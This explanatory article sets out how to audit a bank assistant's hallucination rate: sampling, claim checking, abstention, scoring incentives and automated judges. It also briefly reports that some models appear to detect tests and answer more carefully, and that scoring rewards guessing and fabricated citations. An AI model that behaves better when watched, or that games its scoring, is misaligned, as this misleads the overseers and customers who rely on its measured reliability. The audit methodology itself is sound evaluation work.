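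A random sample also contains few rare questions. If 0.5% of the bank's questions are in Spanish, customers ask about 250 of them a month. A sample of 400 will include two on average, and has a 13% chance of including none. An auditor can solve this by treating Spanish as a separate group, testing perhaps 50 Spanish questions and giving the result a weight of 0.5% in the overall score. The same approach works for rare topics where a mistake could be severe, such as access to a dead customer's account.

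Translating English questions into Spanish is cheaper than collecting questions from Spanish speakers, but the test will then cover what English speakers ask. Public benchmarks don't help much either. Artificial Analysis runs its main index primarily in English and tests other languages separately, with around 400 multiple-choice questions in each. Because the model picks from four options, these tests can't show whether it would make up a detail, such as a fee, in a written answer.

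A question taken from a conversation may be impossible to answer without the earlier messages. A customer might mention in her first message that she has a credit card, and write "and in Spain?" in her third. The auditor can replay the earlier messages and replies, then grade the assistant's new reply to the last message. This preserves the context but keeps the conversation on its original path, even though a different first reply might have led the customer to ask something else.

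The auditor must also decide whether to sample messages or conversations. Sampling messages estimates the share of replies that are false, but this share understates the share of customers who see an error. If 3% of replies are false and errors occur independently, a customer who receives five replies has a 14% chance of seeing at least one error.

### Why adversarial tests cannot measure frequency

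In NIST's pilot programme, adversarial testers tried to get the travel application to state false information confidently. Their instructions suggested asking about fictional landmarks, or for a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. A tester of the bank's assistant might ask, "Since purchases abroad are free on my card, what do I pay for cash?" Purchases abroad are not free on that card, but the assistant may answer as if they were.

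These tests are good at finding faults because testers choose prompts that seem likely to produce a false answer and keep changing them until one does. For the same reason, the failure rate can't be used to estimate how often the product gives false answers in ordinary use. If a tester gets 30 false answers in 100 attempts, a more skilled tester might get 60, and one who gives up sooner might get five. NIST asked its testers how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded and how much effort they took. An auditor should record the same information, because a failure that took two attempts is more worrying than one that took 200.

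The auditor has to go back to the logs to find out how often a fault affects customers. Suppose a tester finds that the assistant often goes wrong when a customer asks about two charges in one message. The auditor searches the December logs and finds 600 such messages. It tests a random sample of them, rather than the tester's own prompts, and finds that 30% of the replies are false, so the fault produces about 180 false replies a month. If the logs contained no such messages, the bank might still want to fix the fault in case a customer sends one next month, especially if the error could be severe.

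### Field tests with human users

NIST's pilot also included field testing, in which people used the applications for ordinary purposes. Testers planned their own trips or meals, or asked about a television series while trying to avoid spoilers. They exchanged as many messages as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. NIST combined their answers with trained annotators' judgements to produce a ten-point risk score, in which a higher number is worse.

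| Application | Prepared prompts | Adversarial testers | Field testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel directions | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, but the scores within each row can be compared. The kind of test that produced the highest risk score varied by application. It was adversarial testing for the travel application, field testing for the television one and prepared prompts for the meal planner. The results from prepared prompts may have been erratic because there were so few prompts, three for television and eight for meals. The scores are not error rates, and a pilot with three applications can't establish a general pattern, but the results do suggest that an auditor should not use one kind of test to predict the results of another.

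The users' opinions also differed from the annotators'. In the field test of the travel application, the risk score was 3.06 based on the annotators' judgements and 1.67 based on the users' answers. The meal planner had a similar gap, but users of the television application reported more risk than the annotators did. A survey showing that customers are satisfied is therefore poor evidence of accuracy.

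A field test would be most useful to the bank for long conversations, which are hard to recreate from logs. But recruited testers have no real money at stake and may not ask what worried customers ask.

### Repeated and reworded questions

Asking each question once can hide how unreliable a product is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same reasoning. The researchers asked every model each question six times, then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of a family's four questions four times.

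GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right and would pass 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 dropped from 93.4% on single attempts to 73.7% on families, and the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 68.7% to 18.6%. Gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on families.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of failing each attempt, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions it got wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

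An auditor needs to know whether an error is consistent or occasional. If a bank's assistant gives the wrong overdraft charge every time, every customer who asks is affected, and the cause may be an incorrect source document. If it gives the wrong charge once in 20 attempts, a test that asks only once will usually miss the problem.

Rewording a question matters as much as repeating it. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family of four variants, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A correct answer to "What does it cost to use my card in Spain?" is therefore limited evidence that the model will answer "card spain charge" correctly.

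The percentages don't apply to the bank's assistant. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development, so the set is harder for models than everyday use. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the assistant handles only text. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

Repetition also reduces the number of questions an audit can cover. Asking each question four times in each of four wordings would use all 400 responses on only 25 questions. Replies to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so 400 different questions give a better estimate of the overall rate. The bank's auditor could keep its 400 single questions and add a separate consistency test of ten high-stakes questions, which would take another 160 responses.

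### Keeping the questions from the vendor

A vendor that knows the questions can tune the product to them, and questions from public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data by accident. Benchmark designers therefore keep some questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions. For FACTS, the data-science platform Kaggle runs all the evaluations, and part of each test remains private.

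One way to check for leakage is to compare models' scores on public and private questions. When Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models in October 2026, the average difference was 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100, so there was little sign that models had an advantage on the public questions. It made the comparison when the current version of the test launched, and the gap could grow as the public questions circulate.

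The bank's auditor can keep its questions secret before the test but not afterwards, because they end up in the vendor's logs. The vendor will also want to see the false answers to correct them. Those corrections help customers, but they make the January questions a poor measure of the overall error rate in March. The auditor should repeat the old questions to see which answers changed, and draw a new random sample to estimate the current rate. If the assistant got 1% of the old questions wrong and 3% of the new ones, the most likely explanation would be that the vendor had corrected the answers in the test but few others.

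Some recent models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested. If a model answers more carefully during tests, the measured hallucination rate will be lower than the rate customers experience.

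## Deciding what is true and what counts as an error

Once the bank's auditor has collected its 400 responses, it must decide which contain hallucinations. It can quickly check a one-line reply about a fee against the price list. A longer reply can mix true and false statements, so the auditor breaks it into claims and checks each one.

### Checking one answer claim by claim

Suppose that in January a customer asks what it costs to use a card in Spain. The assistant replies: "Your card is a great choice for Spain. We charge 2% on purchases in euros and nothing on cash withdrawals. You don't need to tell us before you travel. If you lose the card, you can freeze it in the app. Most Spanish shops accept it."

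The auditor drops "a great choice" because it is an opinion, rewrites the rest as claims that make sense on their own, and then looks for a source for each.

| Claim | What the auditor finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The bank charges 2% on card purchases in euros | The price list gives 2% | Supported |
| The bank charges nothing for cash withdrawals in euros | The price list gives 4% | Contradicted |
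| Customers don't need to tell the bank before they travel | The card terms agree | Supported |
| Customers can freeze a lost card in the app | The app guide explains how | Supported |
| Most shops in Spain accept the card | No bank document covers this | Unverifiable |

The reply fails because of the claim about cash withdrawals. The claim about Spanish shops is harder to classify. It may well be true, but the product's sources don't support it, so the auditor counts it as a hallucination. The auditor also records contradicted and unsupported claims separately, because some readers will care only about contradicted ones. Counted by claim, this reply's hallucination rate is 40%, or 20% if only the contradicted claim counts.

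Some sentences have more than one meaning. If the assistant wrote "There is no fee for purchases and withdrawals under €50", the limit might apply to both or only to withdrawals. Claimify, a tool introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), drops a sentence if the context doesn't settle its meaning. This avoids checking a claim the writer never made, but in an audit it could hide a problem, since the customer still has to act on the sentence. The bank's auditor would do better to count unclear sentences separately.

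### How reliable the methods are

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced claim-by-claim checking for long answers from language models in *FActScore*. They asked three AI products for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split the biographies into short statements, which other annotators checked against Wikipedia. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single grade for each sentence would have hidden which parts were supported. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's statements and 71% of those from Perplexity, which could search the web.

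Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic checker. The best version for each product came within two percentage points of the human score. It was less reliable on individual statements, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

A fixed source such as Wikipedia leaves out many true facts. *HalluLens* (2025) describes SAFE, a 2024 checker that uses live Google searches instead. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared SAFE and the Wikipedia-based FActScore with human checkers on 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with the humans 70% of the time, SAFE 84% and the paper's own method 89%. The humans could use the whole internet, and the paper attributes FActScore's low agreement mainly to its narrow source. An auditor's choice of source can therefore change many verdicts.

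Agreement figures like these can make a checker look better than it is. If nine in ten claims are true, a checker that passes everything will agree with people 90% of the time without catching any errors. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported sentences a checker passes and the share of unsupported sentences it catches. Guessing scores 50%. The automated checkers tested averaged between 54% and 70%, and SAFE scored lowest. In one set-up, a checker judged 79% of sentences correctly but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. Searching again for the doubtful parts raised the share caught to 52%, while doubling the number of search results lowered it to 11%. That experiment used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so an auditor with a current model can probably do better but would still need to measure by how much.

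Splitting an answer into claims is more reliable than checking those claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors examined 410 claims a model had extracted and found only one that misstated the original answer, plus another 13 that made no sense without their context.

A tool can also miss claims, which then go unchecked. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four tools on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the text, but they left out 44% of the checkable details. Claimify's were just as faithful and left out 12%.

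### Checking citations

If a reply cites a source, the auditor also has to check whether the source exists, says what the reply attributes to it, and is trustworthy.

A search for a cited work can fail even when the work exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open-weight models 900 questions about law, science and medicine, and used an automated judge to look up their citations on the web. During the study, the judge's searches became less reliable, and it started to label real works as fabricated. Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds. An auditor can watch for this problem by regularly testing its checker on citations it knows are real.

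The auditor also needs a rule for citations that are partly wrong. Naboulsi counts a wrong year as an ordinary error if the citation still leads to the right work, but he counts a citation as a fabrication if its details identify a different real work.

Someone has to read the relevant passage to find out whether a source supports a claim, because a citation alone is weak evidence. Min and colleagues found that 36.0% of Perplexity's supported sentences had citations, compared with 37.6% of its unsupported ones. The product has changed since 2023, but a citation can still look just as convincing when the source does not support the claim.

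The bank's assistant could pass both checks and still mislead a customer. In April it might quote the old 2% fee and link to the old fee sheet. That sheet exists and says 2%, but it is out of date, so it fails the third check.

### Errors per claim and per answer

A low error rate per claim can mean a high error rate per answer. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false and an answer contains 20 independent claims, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so about 18% of answers contain at least one error. With five claims per answer, about 5% do.

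Errors often aren't independent. If the assistant retrieves the wrong document, it may get several claims wrong in one reply and none in the next. Suppose the bank's 50,000 monthly answers contained 20 claims each, and 10,000 of the million claims were false. If the errors were independent, about 9,100 answers would contain at least one false claim. If every answer with errors had exactly four, only 2,500 would.

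Min and colleagues found more errors in the later parts of biographies, so an auditor who checks only the opening sentences to save money will probably underestimate the error rate.

Splitting claims more finely can also lower the rate. The four tools that Metropolitansky and Larson compared extracted between 7,420 and 27,717 claims from the same Copilot answers. An auditor of the bank's reply about Spain could add three true claims: "The bank has an app", "The app works with cards" and "Cards can be lost". The rate would then fall from two hallucinated claims out of five (40%) to two out of eight (25%), although the customer reads the same text.

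Auditors who report the share of claims that are false also have to choose how to average it across replies. Suppose one reply makes one claim, which is false, and another makes nine, all true. Pooling the claims gives an error rate of 10%. Averaging the two replies' own rates, as FActScore does, gives 50%, because each reply counts equally no matter how many claims it makes.

### When the product declines to answer

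Suppose the bank's assistant declines 100 of the 400 questions, answers 288 correctly and gets 12 wrong. Its 300 attempted answers contain 1,500 claims, and the 12 wrong answers contain 15 hallucinated claims between them.

| Denominator | Calculation | Hallucination rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 12 ÷ 400 | 3% | How often a question leads to a hallucinated answer |
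| Attempted answers | 12 ÷ 300 | 4% | How often an answer is wrong when the assistant gives one |
| Responses that were not correct | 12 ÷ 112 | 11% | How often the assistant answers wrongly instead of declining |
| All claims | 15 ÷ 1,500 | 1% | How much of what the assistant states is hallucinated |

All four rates are correct. For its benchmark, Artificial Analysis uses the rate that divides by the number of responses that were not correct. A vendor would probably prefer to advertise the 1% rate, but a customer deciding whether to trust a reply needs the 4% rate.

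The vendor could lower the 3% error rate by making the assistant decline more often. If it declined 200 of the 400 questions and got six of the rest wrong, the rate would fall to 1.5% of all responses and 3% of attempted answers, but half of the customers would get no answer. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of abstentions and the average number of facts per answer alongside the score.

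The auditor should also check whether the abstentions were justified. If the bank's documents contained answers to 80 of the 100 declined questions, the assistant probably has a retrieval problem or a filter that is too strict. If they contained answers to only five, the assistant was usually right to decline.

Questions that have no answer test for the opposite mistake. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented microbe species and explicitly allowed them to reply "NA". The share of replies that treated the species as real ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The bank's auditor could ask about the fees on an account the bank has never offered.

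Some replies fall between an answer and an abstention. "The fee is probably 2%, but please check" still gives the customer a number, so the auditor should verify it. "The bank has no fee for this" is a factual claim, even if the assistant writes it because it found no relevant document.

### Whether scoring rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so over time they select for guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

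During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. A mathematical result shows that, under simplified assumptions, the pretrained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts will be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but a benchmark that gives no credit for declining discourages this.

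Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extend the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proposing that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a model that is 75% sure breaks even by answering (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0), and a model that is less sure should decline.

They tested the idea with four models and 4,326 factual questions. As a safeguard, each model answered twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question included a stated one-point penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised all four models' scores. With a stated penalty of three or nine points, every model scored below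 zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a rival to the bank's assistant answers all 400 questions and gets 24 wrong. Its accuracy is 94%, against 72% for the bank's assistant, but it gives twice as many wrong answers. With a three-point penalty, the rival still wins, by 304 points to 252. With a nine-point penalty, the bank's assistant wins, by 180 to 160. The two tie at a penalty of a little over seven points, so the bank should prefer its cautious assistant only if one wrong answer does more harm than about seven correct ones do good.

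Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) dispute OpenAI's diagnosis in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that hallucination comes from the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In their view, a transformer continues patterns in text and cannot detect that it lacks a fact. They argue that better incentives might make it guess less often, but only an external checker can stop it from stating falsehoods.

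Two training studies suggest this view is too pessimistic about what models can learn. Models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) hallucinated less as the researchers raised the confidence required for an answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Neither result shows that a useful model can avoid every error, so an external check may still be worthwhile.

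Sources also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on all possible inputs. OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can always abstain. Both claims can be true, because a model that declines every question never states a falsehood but also never gives the correct answer.

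Xing, an academic critic of OpenAI's proposal, argues that companies selling consumer chatbots have little reason to change, because users want confident answers and estimating a model's certainty takes extra computing power. A bank may have a stronger incentive because it has to handle the complaints and refunds.

### Where reference answers fail

An auditor's verdicts are only as accurate as its reference answers. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of Perplexity's statements that annotators had marked as unsupported. The annotators had been wrong about three. In another case, Wikipedia was inconsistent about the film *Kick*. A table listed one award, while the article's text mentioned several and cited a news story that did not support this. Perplexity had repeated the article text's error.

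Suppose the bank's auditor rechecks the 12 replies it failed and finds that two were correct but had been marked wrong because of an outdated price list. The failure rate falls from 3% to 2.5%. Rechecking only the failures can never raise the rate. The same outdated list could have led the auditor to pass wrong replies, so it should also recheck a random sample of the passes.

Some facts, such as prices, change over time, so the auditor should compare each reply with the price list that applied when the assistant gave it. Live web searches help with recent facts, but the results may be different next month. The auditor should save a copy of every page it relies on so that others can repeat the check.

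Some questions have no agreed answer. Min and colleagues warn that their method does not suit debatable facts or sources that often conflict. If the bank's card terms and price list give different withdrawal fees, the auditor cannot choose whichever one makes the reply correct. It should ask the bank which document governs, preferably before seeing the replies. If the bank doesn't know, the auditor should leave the question out of the hallucination rate and report the conflict.

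Auditors also can't check claims that depend on private information they don't have. If the assistant tells a customer that their account is exempt from foreign fees, the auditor needs to know the account type to check this. The accounts the bank opened for the auditor help because the auditor knows their details. In a related example from OpenAI's paper, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, but the model answers about mobiles, an error nobody could identify from the text alone.

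A reply can also mislead without containing a false claim. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, factually accurate biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. At the bank, "You can withdraw cash at any machine in Spain" is true, but a customer who asked about costs needs to know about the 4% fee.

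Claim-by-claim checking will pass such a reply. To catch the omission, the auditor has to list the facts a good answer must include before reading the replies, as Saturn did for its financial questions. The auditor should report omissions separately from hallucinations.

### Grading severity

FActScore gives every claim equal weight, although some errors do far more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a capacity sign in a lift, where overstating the limit is more dangerous than a small mistake in a student's revision notes. They leave the scale to whoever runs the test, so the bank and its auditor have to agree on one. It could look like this:

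| Grade | Likely result if a customer acts on the reply | Example | Wrong answers out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A little lost time | The reply gives the wrong name for a menu in the app | 5 |
| Moderate | A small charge or a complaint | The reply says cash withdrawals in euros are free | 4 |
| Severe | Material loss or harm | The reply tells a customer that a stolen card can wait until they get home | 3 |

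The auditor should grade the harm that a reply could cause, even if nobody has acted on it yet. That harm can depend on the direction of the error. A customer who reads that withdrawals are free may pay an unexpected fee, while one who reads that they cost 8% may just use another card. "Material" also needs a definition, such as a loss above an agreed amount. Without one, the vendor will tend to call borderline errors moderate, and an insurer will tend to call them severe.

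### Why two auditors can report different rates

Suppose that eight of the 12 wrong answers contain a contradicted claim and the other four contain only unsupported ones. Another 15 replies state nothing false but leave out an important fee. Three auditors could honestly report very different rates from these 400 responses:

- One who counts only contradicted claims and divides by all responses reports 8 ÷ 400, or 2%.
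- One who also counts unsupported claims reports 12 ÷ 400, or 3%.
- One who also counts omissions and divides by attempted answers reports 27 ÷ 300, or 9%.

Published studies are also hard to combine because they define hallucination differently. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources and did not pool their results, partly for this reason.

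Auditors can disagree even when they follow the same written rules. Metropolitansky and Larson asked three people who knew the field to mark which sentences contained a factual claim, a step that comes before judging whether the claims are true. In the first practice round, their agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.72 after they discussed their differences and practised again.

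The bank can make two audits easier to compare by asking both auditors to set their rules before they see any replies and to report the label, source and severity grade for every claim. It could then recalculate the 9% using the rules that produced the 2%, and see whether the auditors disagree about the assistant or only about what to count.

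## Grading answers with people and with automated judges

After the bank and its auditor agree on what counts as a hallucination, people or automated judges have to apply that definition to 400 replies. People are slow and sometimes disagree with each other. Automated judges are fast and cheap, but they also make mistakes, and when hallucinations are rare, the accurate replies a judge wrongly flags can outnumber the actual hallucinations.

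### How people grade

The auditor writes down the grading rules, with examples of borderline replies. Two people who know the subject then grade every reply without seeing each other's grades, and a third settles the disagreements. A practice round helps. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts checked whether medical reviews supported individual facts in AI-written conclusions. They agreed on 64% of the facts in the first round and 72% in the second, after discussing their differences and refining the rules. A third doctor settled the remaining disagreements.

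The graders should not know which vendor built the product or what result it hopes for. The auditor can remove names from the replies and mix in replies from another assistant. It should also hide any grade given by an automated judge, as *CrossHallu* (2026) did by showing its annotator only the question, reference answer and response. Automated judges need blinding too. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels identifying whose answer a judge is grading can bias it in either direction.

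Suppose the bank's two graders produce these results:

| | Grader B fails the reply | Grader B passes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A fails the reply | 8 | 6 |
| Grader A passes the reply | 4 | 382 |

They agree on 390 of 400 replies, or 97.5%, but with so few errors most of that agreement could arise by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

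Grader A fails 3.5% of replies and grader B fails 3%, so chance agreement is 0.035 × 0.03 + 0.965 × 0.97 = 0.937. Kappa is therefore (0.975 − 0.937) ÷ (1 − 0.937), or about 0.60, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both graders failed only eight of the 18 replies that at least one of them failed. If the adjudicator upholds four of the ten disputed failures, the final count is 12 wrong replies, or 3%.

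A weakness of kappa is that it tends to be low when one grade is rare. Another measure, AC1, handles rare grades differently and gives 0.97 for the same table. *CrossHallu* reported both measures to check for this problem, and both were 0.82. The bank's auditor should publish the four counts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### How often human graders agree

Agreement between graders depends heavily on what they can check answers against. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared answers from 17 models with verified reference answers, and their agreement (kappa) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), annotators could consult outside sources when a short reference answer did not settle the matter, and kappa was 0.81 on 300 answers.

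Agreement was much lower in *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), where fact-checking specialists judged claims about current events. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the rules. One claim was that "most states" openly see a serious legitimacy problem in the structure of the UN Security Council, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. Agreement about the bank's fees should be closer to the first case than the last, provided the auditor has a complete price list.

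Careful grading is also slow and expensive. The medical experts needed about six minutes per fact, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) puts the cost of checking a claim from scratch at about $7.50. At those rates, checking the 1,500 claims in the bank's replies would take each grader 150 hours or cost $11,250. It would probably take less time and money in practice, because checking a fee against a price list is quicker than reading a medical review.

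### What an automated judge does

An automated judge receives the customer's question, the product's reply and usually a reference answer or source document. Its instructions define a hallucination and specify the output format, such as "pass" or "fail" with a reason. An auditor can also ask the judge to quote the sentence that contains the error and the passage that contradicts it, which makes the grade easier for a person to check.

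Small differences in the instructions can change a judge's grades substantially. Valjakka and colleagues had seven judges grade 900 answers from three small models. One set of instructions treated any detail that was not in the short reference answer as a hallucination, while another counted only contradictions and false details. Of the 147 correct answers from one model, Mistral-7B, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 under the first set and 40 under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar results under both, so the effect also depends on how a judge interprets an ambiguous rule.

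The bank's auditor should therefore ask the judge separately whether the product's documents support the reply and whether the current price list contradicts it. The report should name the judge, its version and its instructions. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that switching to another judge changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

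### Where automated judges fail

A judge may have the same false belief as the product it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge. The judge had no reference answers, which made this a severe test, but the result shows why an auditor should supply them.

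Adding more judges helps less than it might seem, because averaging their scores can't remove an error they share (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge made many of the same mistakes.

Judges can also favour answers that resemble their own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) explains that this bias is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answer simply for being better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over an equally poor one from another model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both writing style and the data used in later stages of training affect the bias. A pass-or-fail check against a price list is probably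 less prone to it than a choice between two essays, but the auditor should still pick a judge from a different developer than the one behind the bank's assistant.

Specialist facts are hard to grade without the right source passage. *MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contains 646 pairs of nearly identical medical answers, with a small factual error in one answer of each pair. Its main score, macro F1, accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and giving every answer the same label earns 33%. Without the correct source passage, no automated method scored much above 60%. Clinicians working from a retrieved passage scored 53%. A strong model scored 91% with the right passage and about 35% with a wrong one. The dataset includes only errors that fooled a model, so ordinary mistakes should be easier to catch.

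If the auditor gives its judge the bank assistant's own document store in April, the judge will check answers against the old fee sheet and pass the wrong answer of 2%. Kwok and colleagues improved their results from 61% to 74% by having the system decline to judge when the passage did not match the question well. This wouldn't help here, because the old fee sheet matches the question perfectly.

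Some automated judges rely on what they learned in training even when they are given the right reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against them. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The risk is greater for well-known facts that have recently changed, such as a national limit on insured deposits, than for one bank's withdrawal fee, which a judge is unlikely to have learned.

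A checklist of what a good answer must include can miss false statements that nobody expected. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors into medical answers and scored both versions with existing checklists. The score often did not change. The checklists' ability to tell the versions apart was at most 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 380 pairs with tied scores, a tool that searched for evidence on each claim caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged something in 55% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those flags were justified. The bank's auditor therefore needs a check for false claims in addition to a checklist.

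### How accurate the judges are

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real errors it catches, and specificity is the share of correct answers it passes. Few studies report them, but readers can calculate them from the published counts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini with human grades on TruthfulQA. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The other two rows pool the results from Valjakka and colleagues' better instructions.

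| Judge and task | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, 1,853 TruthfulQA answers | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Judge of GPT-4o's legal answers | 96.8% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4, 900 general-knowledge answers | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, the same 900 answers | 85.5% | 89.2% |

These judges caught most errors, but they also flagged 8% to 15% of correct answers. At the 15% rate, a judge would flag about 58 of the bank's 388 correct replies, nearly five times the number of real errors. Newer judges given the bank's price list may do much better, but the auditor has to measure this.

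Some errors are harder for automated judges to classify than others. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) tested a judge on the work of AI agents in industrial tasks. The judge's agreement with people was moderate to substantial for errors it could check in one place (kappa of at least 0.60) but slight for those that required reasoning across several steps (0.21 at most). At the bank, a reply that combines two charges may be harder to grade than one that quotes a single fee.

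A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%, though the two annotators graded different samples. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies. In one of those studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

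Some of the judges' apparent mistakes are human grading errors. *DeepFact* (2026) asked experts to regrade 30 claims on which an automated checker disagreed with the original human label. Without knowing the source of either label, the experts sided with the checker on 28. They could use AI tools, which might have made the same mistakes as the checker. Wilde and colleagues had senior fact-checkers review more than 200 claims that their judge had flagged and experts had passed. In 60% of cases, the flag was right or the claim was ambiguous. An auditor who measures a judge against human grades should therefore have someone adjudicate the disagreements first.

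An auditor who tests an automated judge on planted errors will probably overestimate how many real errors it catches. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that scored 99.6% on hallucinations that a model had produced on request. The same approach scored between 66% and 69% on hallucinations that arose naturally.

### Correcting the rate for the judge's mistakes

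Suppose the bank's auditor uses a judge with 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity, and it flags 25 of the 400 replies. The flagged rate of 6.25% is not the hallucination rate. If 12 replies are wrong, the judge will catch about ten of them. It will also flag 4% of the 388 correct replies, which is about 15 more, so most of the flags are false alarms.

In general, the flagged rate is the true rate multiplied by sensitivity, plus the share of correct answers multiplied by (1 − specificity). Rearranging this gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

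true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the bank, this is (0.0625 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.0225 ÷ 0.76, or about 3%. With the same 25 flags, the estimate is about 0.3% (0.0025 ÷ 0.74) if specificity is really 94%, and 5.4% if it is 98%. Sensitivity matters much less here. Raising it from 80% to 90% while specificity stays at 96% lowers the estimate only from 3.0% to 2.6%.

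The correction can produce a negative rate, as it does here if specificity is 93%. The true rate can't be negative, so either the estimate of specificity is too low or the sample happened to contain few false alarms. An auditor who gets a negative rate should not report that the product made no errors.

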